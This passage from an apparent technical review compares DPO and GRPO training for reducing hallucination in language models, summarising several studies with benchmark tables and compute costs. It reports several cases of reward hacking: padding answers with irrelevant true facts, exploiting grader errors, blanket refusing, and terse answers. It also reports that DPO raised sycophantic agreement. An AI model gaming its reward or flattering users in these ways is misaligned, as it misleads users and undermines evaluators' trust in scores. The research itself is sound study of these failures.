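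The Meta team then used SFT on 3,000 prompts to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, to reason about facts in a chain of thought before answering. For each prompt, they trained it on the response with the highest VeriScore precision out of ten. Starting from this model, they ran DPO and GRPO separately, using about 4,000 further prompts.

For DPO, they sampled ten responses to each prompt and kept the pair with the largest difference in precision. The difference had to exceed 10 percentage points, and the lengths could differ by at most about 10%. This gave 3,700 pairs. For GRPO, the reward for a correctly formatted response was

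$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbf{1}[\text{a judge prefers the answer to the untrained model's}],$$

where $T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $F$ the number that VeriScore finds support for. The first term is precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. The main run used $\lambda=0$ and $\mu=0.1$, so it rewarded precision and relevance but not detail.

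The table gives averages over the six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the answer to the untrained model's.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| GRPO rewarded for precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
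| GRPO rewarded for precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |

DPO and the main GRPO run reached almost the same precision, and each was ahead on three of the six benchmarks. But GRPO's win rate was 16.6 points higher than DPO's. Removing the relevance reward lowered GRPO's win rate by 10.9 points, so about two thirds of its advantage came from information that the DPO pairs didn't contain.

The remaining third is the better estimate of what online training contributed. With precision as the only reward, GRPO still did somewhat better than DPO on all three measures. Even this comparison is inexact, because DPO's pairs had to match in length and GRPO's samples didn't. The team could also have ranked the DPO pairs by the combined reward, but reports no such run.

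The reward in the last row did not account for relevance. Precision and detail both rose because the model added true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a user asked who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

The study used VeriScore for both training and final grading, although with different underlying models, and no human checked the answers. This matters more for GRPO than for DPO, because online training keeps scoring new responses and so has more chances to reward ones that exploit VeriScore's errors. The reward and the tests covered only the final answer, so the study can't show whether either method reduced ungrounded steps in the chain of thought.

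### Refreshing the pairs between rounds

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models with the three-way reward from the bridge example on questions from CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved web pages. On the CRAG test questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rate of wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and its accuracy rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Without the retrieved pages, wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 16.3% and accuracy from 40.1% to 38.7%.

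An appendix compares this model with ordinary DPO and with four further rounds of DPO, each on new pairs from the latest model. The paper reports the rate of wrong answers and a truthfulness score (accuracy minus that rate), and the other two columns below are calculated from these. The figures are averages over CRAG and three other question sets, with retrieved documents.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
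|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| DPO | 41.0% | 51.1% | 7.9% |
| DPO, first new round | 44.3% | 48.7% | 7.0% |
| DPO, second new round | 45.6% | 45.7% | 8.7% |
| DPO, third new round | 44.3% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| DPO, fourth new round | 40.8% | 42.8% | 16.4% |
| GRPO, abstaining scored as wrong | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| GRPO, three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

New preference pairs improved DPO for three rounds, but the fourth round undid much of the gain. At its best, DPO answered as many questions correctly as GRPO with the three-way reward. GRPO did better only because it declined more of the questions it would otherwise have got wrong. It was correct on 70% of the questions it attempted, compared with 58% for DPO after the third new round and 41% for the untrained model.

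Online sampling alone doesn't explain this, because when the reward scored abstaining as wrong, GRPO almost never abstained and gave more wrong answers than the second and third new rounds of DPO. How the reward scored responses evidently mattered at least as much as when the model generated them.

The DPO pairs also encouraged abstention less than the three-way reward did. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each question. If none was correct, they used "I don't know" as the chosen response and a wrong answer as the rejected one. If at least one was correct, they paired correct responses with wrong ones. A model that answers a question correctly only 1% of the time has a 92% chance of producing at least one correct response in 256 tries ($1-0.99^{256}$). None of the pairs for that question would then train the model to abstain rather than give a wrong answer. In GRPO, most groups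 for the same question would contain no correct answer, so any abstention would earn a positive advantage.

Wei and colleagues could have given DPO the missing comparisons by ranking the sampled responses with the three-way reward. They didn't, so their results can't separate the benefit of online training from the benefit of better labels for hard questions.

The results of online training also depend on how the answers are graded. When a simple rule-based program replaced the language model that graded CRAG answers, GRPO produced a model that declined about 96% of the questions and got none right. Such a program can reject a correct answer because of how it is worded, which makes abstaining safer. With the language model as grader, TruthRL's accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, rose from 83.0% to 84.6%.

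### Starting from a reasoning model

The Meta and TruthRL experiments used chat models that were trained or instructed to reason. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) started from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, which were already reasoning models. Its reward is simpler than VeriScore. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, compares the response with retrieved web pages and gives 0 if anything in it contradicts them and 1 otherwise. One false date that the pages contradict therefore reduces the reward to 0, while "I don't know" gets 1. False claims that the pages neither confirm nor contradict don't lower the reward.

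For the DPO baseline, they sampled eight responses to each prompt and paired the two with the largest difference in VeriScore precision, again keeping their lengths similar. They also ran GRPO with VeriScore as the reward, and with a language model's rating of overall quality. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. The long-answer column shows the percentage of unsupported claims, and the short-answer column shows the percentage of questions answered wrongly. The skills column shows the average over ten benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding.

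| Training | Long answers | Short answers | Skills | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 61.6 | 54.7 |
| SFT | 60.9 | 60.2 | 61.2 | 55.7 |
| DPO | 53.4 | 57.2 | 61.2 | 53.0 |
| GRPO, overall quality | 65.4 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 55.0 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 59.6 | 42.2 |
| GRPO, contradictions | 37.5 | 27.6 | 62.2 | 53.9 |

DPO reduced hallucination in long answers with little loss of other skills, but it did much less for short questions. On Qwen3-4B, it barely changed the short-answer hallucination rate (68.7% to 68.5%). GRPO with the contradiction reward did far better on both models. It also had the highest average on the skill benchmarks for Qwen3-8B.

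The row for GRPO with VeriScore is the fairest comparison with DPO, because DPO's labels also came from VeriScore. GRPO reduced unsupported claims by 21.3 points and DPO by 8.5, but GRPO also lost 12.5 points on AlpacaEval, while DPO lost 1.7. In the Meta study, however, DPO lost more helpfulness than GRPO, and the two methods had similar precision when GRPO was rewarded only for precision.

The amount of training might explain part of this disagreement. Meta's GRPO run used about 16,000 sampled responses, while Chen and colleagues' VeriScore run used about 128,000. A longer run gives the model more chances to remove false claims, but also to exploit the reward with vague but true statements. If so, each study compared the methods at one arbitrary point in the tradeoff between accuracy and helpfulness. Chen and colleagues planned to stop any run that lost more than 10% on a skill benchmark,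 yet the VeriScore model in their table lost 23% on AlpacaEval.

The contradiction reward seems to avoid most of this trade-off. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short questions about people, places and things, the model declined to answer 55% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22% to 40%. The reward still needs the KL penalty, because with a weaker penalty, a model learned to avoid contradictions by writing very short, uninformative answers.

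Chen and colleagues didn't train DPO with this reward because many prompts produce responses with identical scores, which can't form a preference pair. This problem doesn't look prohibitive. If one response in ten is free of contradictions, eight samples will include responses with and without contradictions 57% of the time. GRPO also learns nothing from groups with identical scores, although it can return to those prompts after the model has changed.

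### What the chosen responses teach

In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained two reasoning models with 7 billion parameters each. One was a distillation of DeepSeek-R1, and the other was Skywork-OR1, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning. Like FSPO, their online method checks the chain of thought. GPT-4o-mini splits the chain into single facts and compares them with Wikipedia, and the share of supported facts becomes part of the reward. A correct final answer adds 2, a refusal adds 1, and a wrong answer subtracts 1. Following the required format adds 1, and breaking it subtracts 1.

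Two of the baselines use preference pairs. The one labeled DPO takes its chosen responses from DeepSeek-R1. The other, Tian and colleagues' method, uses the model's own most factual responses as the chosen ones. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers and refusals on 300 SimpleQA questions, averaged over five runs, along with accuracy on the science questions of GPQA.

| Training | R1 distillation: wrong / declined | GPQA | Skywork: wrong / declined | GPQA |
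|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 / 34.3 | 45.5 | 59.5 / 35.7 | 45.0 |
| DPO, chosen responses from R1 | 76.3 / 19.1 | 40.4 | 81.3 / 12.9 | 44.3 |
| DPO, chosen responses from the model | 61.7 / 36.5 | 43.7 | 44.3 / 54.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO, TruthRL's reward | 50.7 / 46.1 | 44.3 | 49.1 / 46.6 | 46.4 |
| GRPO, KnowRL's reward | 48.3 / 48.9 | 47.0 | 40.2 / 56.6 | 48.9 |

When R1's answers were the chosen responses, both models declined to answer much less often and gave many more wrong answers. R1 stores far more facts than a 7-billion-parameter model, and the smaller models seem to have copied its tendency to answer without gaining much of its knowledge. The R1 distillation's share of correct answers rose only from 3.2% to 4.6%. These results match the earlier evidence that off-policy chosen responses can teach a model to guess.

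When DPO uses the models' own responses, the results depend on the starting model. For Skywork, DPO gave fewer wrong answers than GRPO with TruthRL's reward and came within about four points of KnowRL. For the R1 distillation, DPO had almost no effect. That model had appeared to improve by 18 points in a single run without random sampling, so one run on 300 questions can be very unreliable.

KnowRL's gain on SimpleQA also came almost entirely from refusing. The R1 distillation was right on 4.9% of the questions it attempted before training and 5.5% afterwards, while Skywork's figure fell from 7.5% to 7.3%. The models became more cautious without getting better at choosing which questions to decline. Refusing more often may be the best policy on questions they nearly always get wrong, but SimpleQA can't show whether they also refuse easier questions they could answer. On a Chinese version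 of the test, the R1 distillation's wrong answers fell from 60% to 28%, and its correct answers from about 7% to 3%.

Before training, the R1 distillation gave wrong answers to 78.0% of the SimpleQA questions. Training with a reward of 1 for refusing lowered this to 57.7%. When Ren and colleagues changed that reward to −1 and kept everything else the same, the rate after training was 78.7%. In this experiment, fresh samples and a factual check on every chain of thought therefore didn't reduce wrong answers unless the model was also rewarded for refusing.

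The check on the chain may have improved the reasoning in other ways. The share of supported facts in the chains rose during training, which is expected because the reward included that measure. Ren and colleagues don't report the same measure for the models trained on preference pairs, so their comparison doesn't show which method produces better-grounded chains.

### DPO as a stage before reinforcement learning

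Developers don't have to choose between the two methods. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, that went through SFT, then DPO, then online reinforcement learning. The report includes scores after every stage, which most developers don't publish. These are the percentages for the 7-billion-parameter version:

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
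|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 |
| GPQA | 45.8 | 48.6 | 46.2 |
| MMLU | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

Accuracy on PopQA, the most direct test of factual recall in the table, rose by 3.9 points with DPO and then fell by one point with online reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used about 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, and its rewards didn't target factual recall. It did improve other skills, such as following precise instructions, where the score on one benchmark rose from 75.9% to 88.2%.

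The DPO stage didn't target facts either. For each of 200,000 prompts, the chosen response came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Both models wrote chains of thought, and the pairing assumes that the larger model usually reasons better. Further SFT on Qwen3-32B's responses made Olmo worse, but DPO, which contrasted them with the weaker responses, improved it. Ettinger and colleagues describe this stage as preparing the model for reinforcement learning.

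The rise on PopQA doesn't establish that the model hallucinated less, because the score counts correct answers and doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions. In the KnowRL experiments, DPO on a stronger model's responses also raised the number of correct answers slightly, but it raised the number of wrong ones far more. Olmo may have attempted more questions after DPO, and the published scores can't rule that out.

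A DPO stage can also make a model agree with users who are wrong. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tested the stages of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and found that its rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO, and that online reinforcement learning didn't reverse the increase. The responses in these DPO pairs were generated with reasoning disabled, so they aren't the pairs that trained Olmo 3 Think. But half of them were built the same way, by pairing a strong model's response with a weak one's, and training on that half alone produced more sycophancy than training on pairs ranked by a GPT judge. A model with this tendency could do better on PopQA and still answer "Orr" whenever the user suggests it.

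### Computing costs and tuning

DPO used far less compute than reinforcement learning in the Olmo project. For the 32-billion-parameter model, a full search over learning rates for DPO took about 18 hours with 64 GPUs per candidate, so each run used at most about 1,150 GPU-hours. The first reinforcement learning runs took about five days. The team later continued the best one for 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours, and its performance was still improving when they stopped. These figures exclude the compute used to generate the DPO responses.

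In smaller factuality experiments, much of the work is checking claims, and DPO doesn't always need fewer checks than GRPO. Meta's DPO data required about 40,000 scored responses, ten for each prompt, while its GRPO run used four for each prompt. Developers can run DPO's checks at any time before training and reuse the results, but GRPO has to wait for checks at every step. The original VeriScore program took about two minutes to check each response, so the Meta team rebuilt it to take less than five seconds. Their GRPO run used 40 GPUs for training and sampling and another 32 for checking claims, whereas the DPO training run used 16.

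Chen and colleagues made this process two to four times as fast by checking a whole response at once instead of claim by claim. Online training can also run on modest hardware. In KnowRL, Ren and colleagues trained each of their 7-billion-parameter models on a single GPU by updating only a small set of added weights, although they relied on GPT-4o-mini for the checks.

Tuning effort is harder to compare. Wei and colleagues describe a search over batch sizes, learning rates and training lengths, with 54 possible combinations. The search didn't include DPO's β, which made a large difference in the earlier AlpacaEval experiments. Most of the studies that favor GRPO for factual answers introduce a new online method, so the researchers had more reason to refine its reward than to improve the DPO baseline. The Utrecht comparison also favored GRPO, but it gave the two methods different training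 signals.

The same problem can favor DPO. *Staying VIGILant* (2026) proposes a DPO-based method for models that read images and reports that, on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it reduced hallucination on benchmarks more than GRPO did, although GRPO was competitive on visual mathematics. The GRPO baseline was rewarded for accuracy on POPE's yes/no questions, while the DPO-based method learned from pairs designed to make the model depend on the image.
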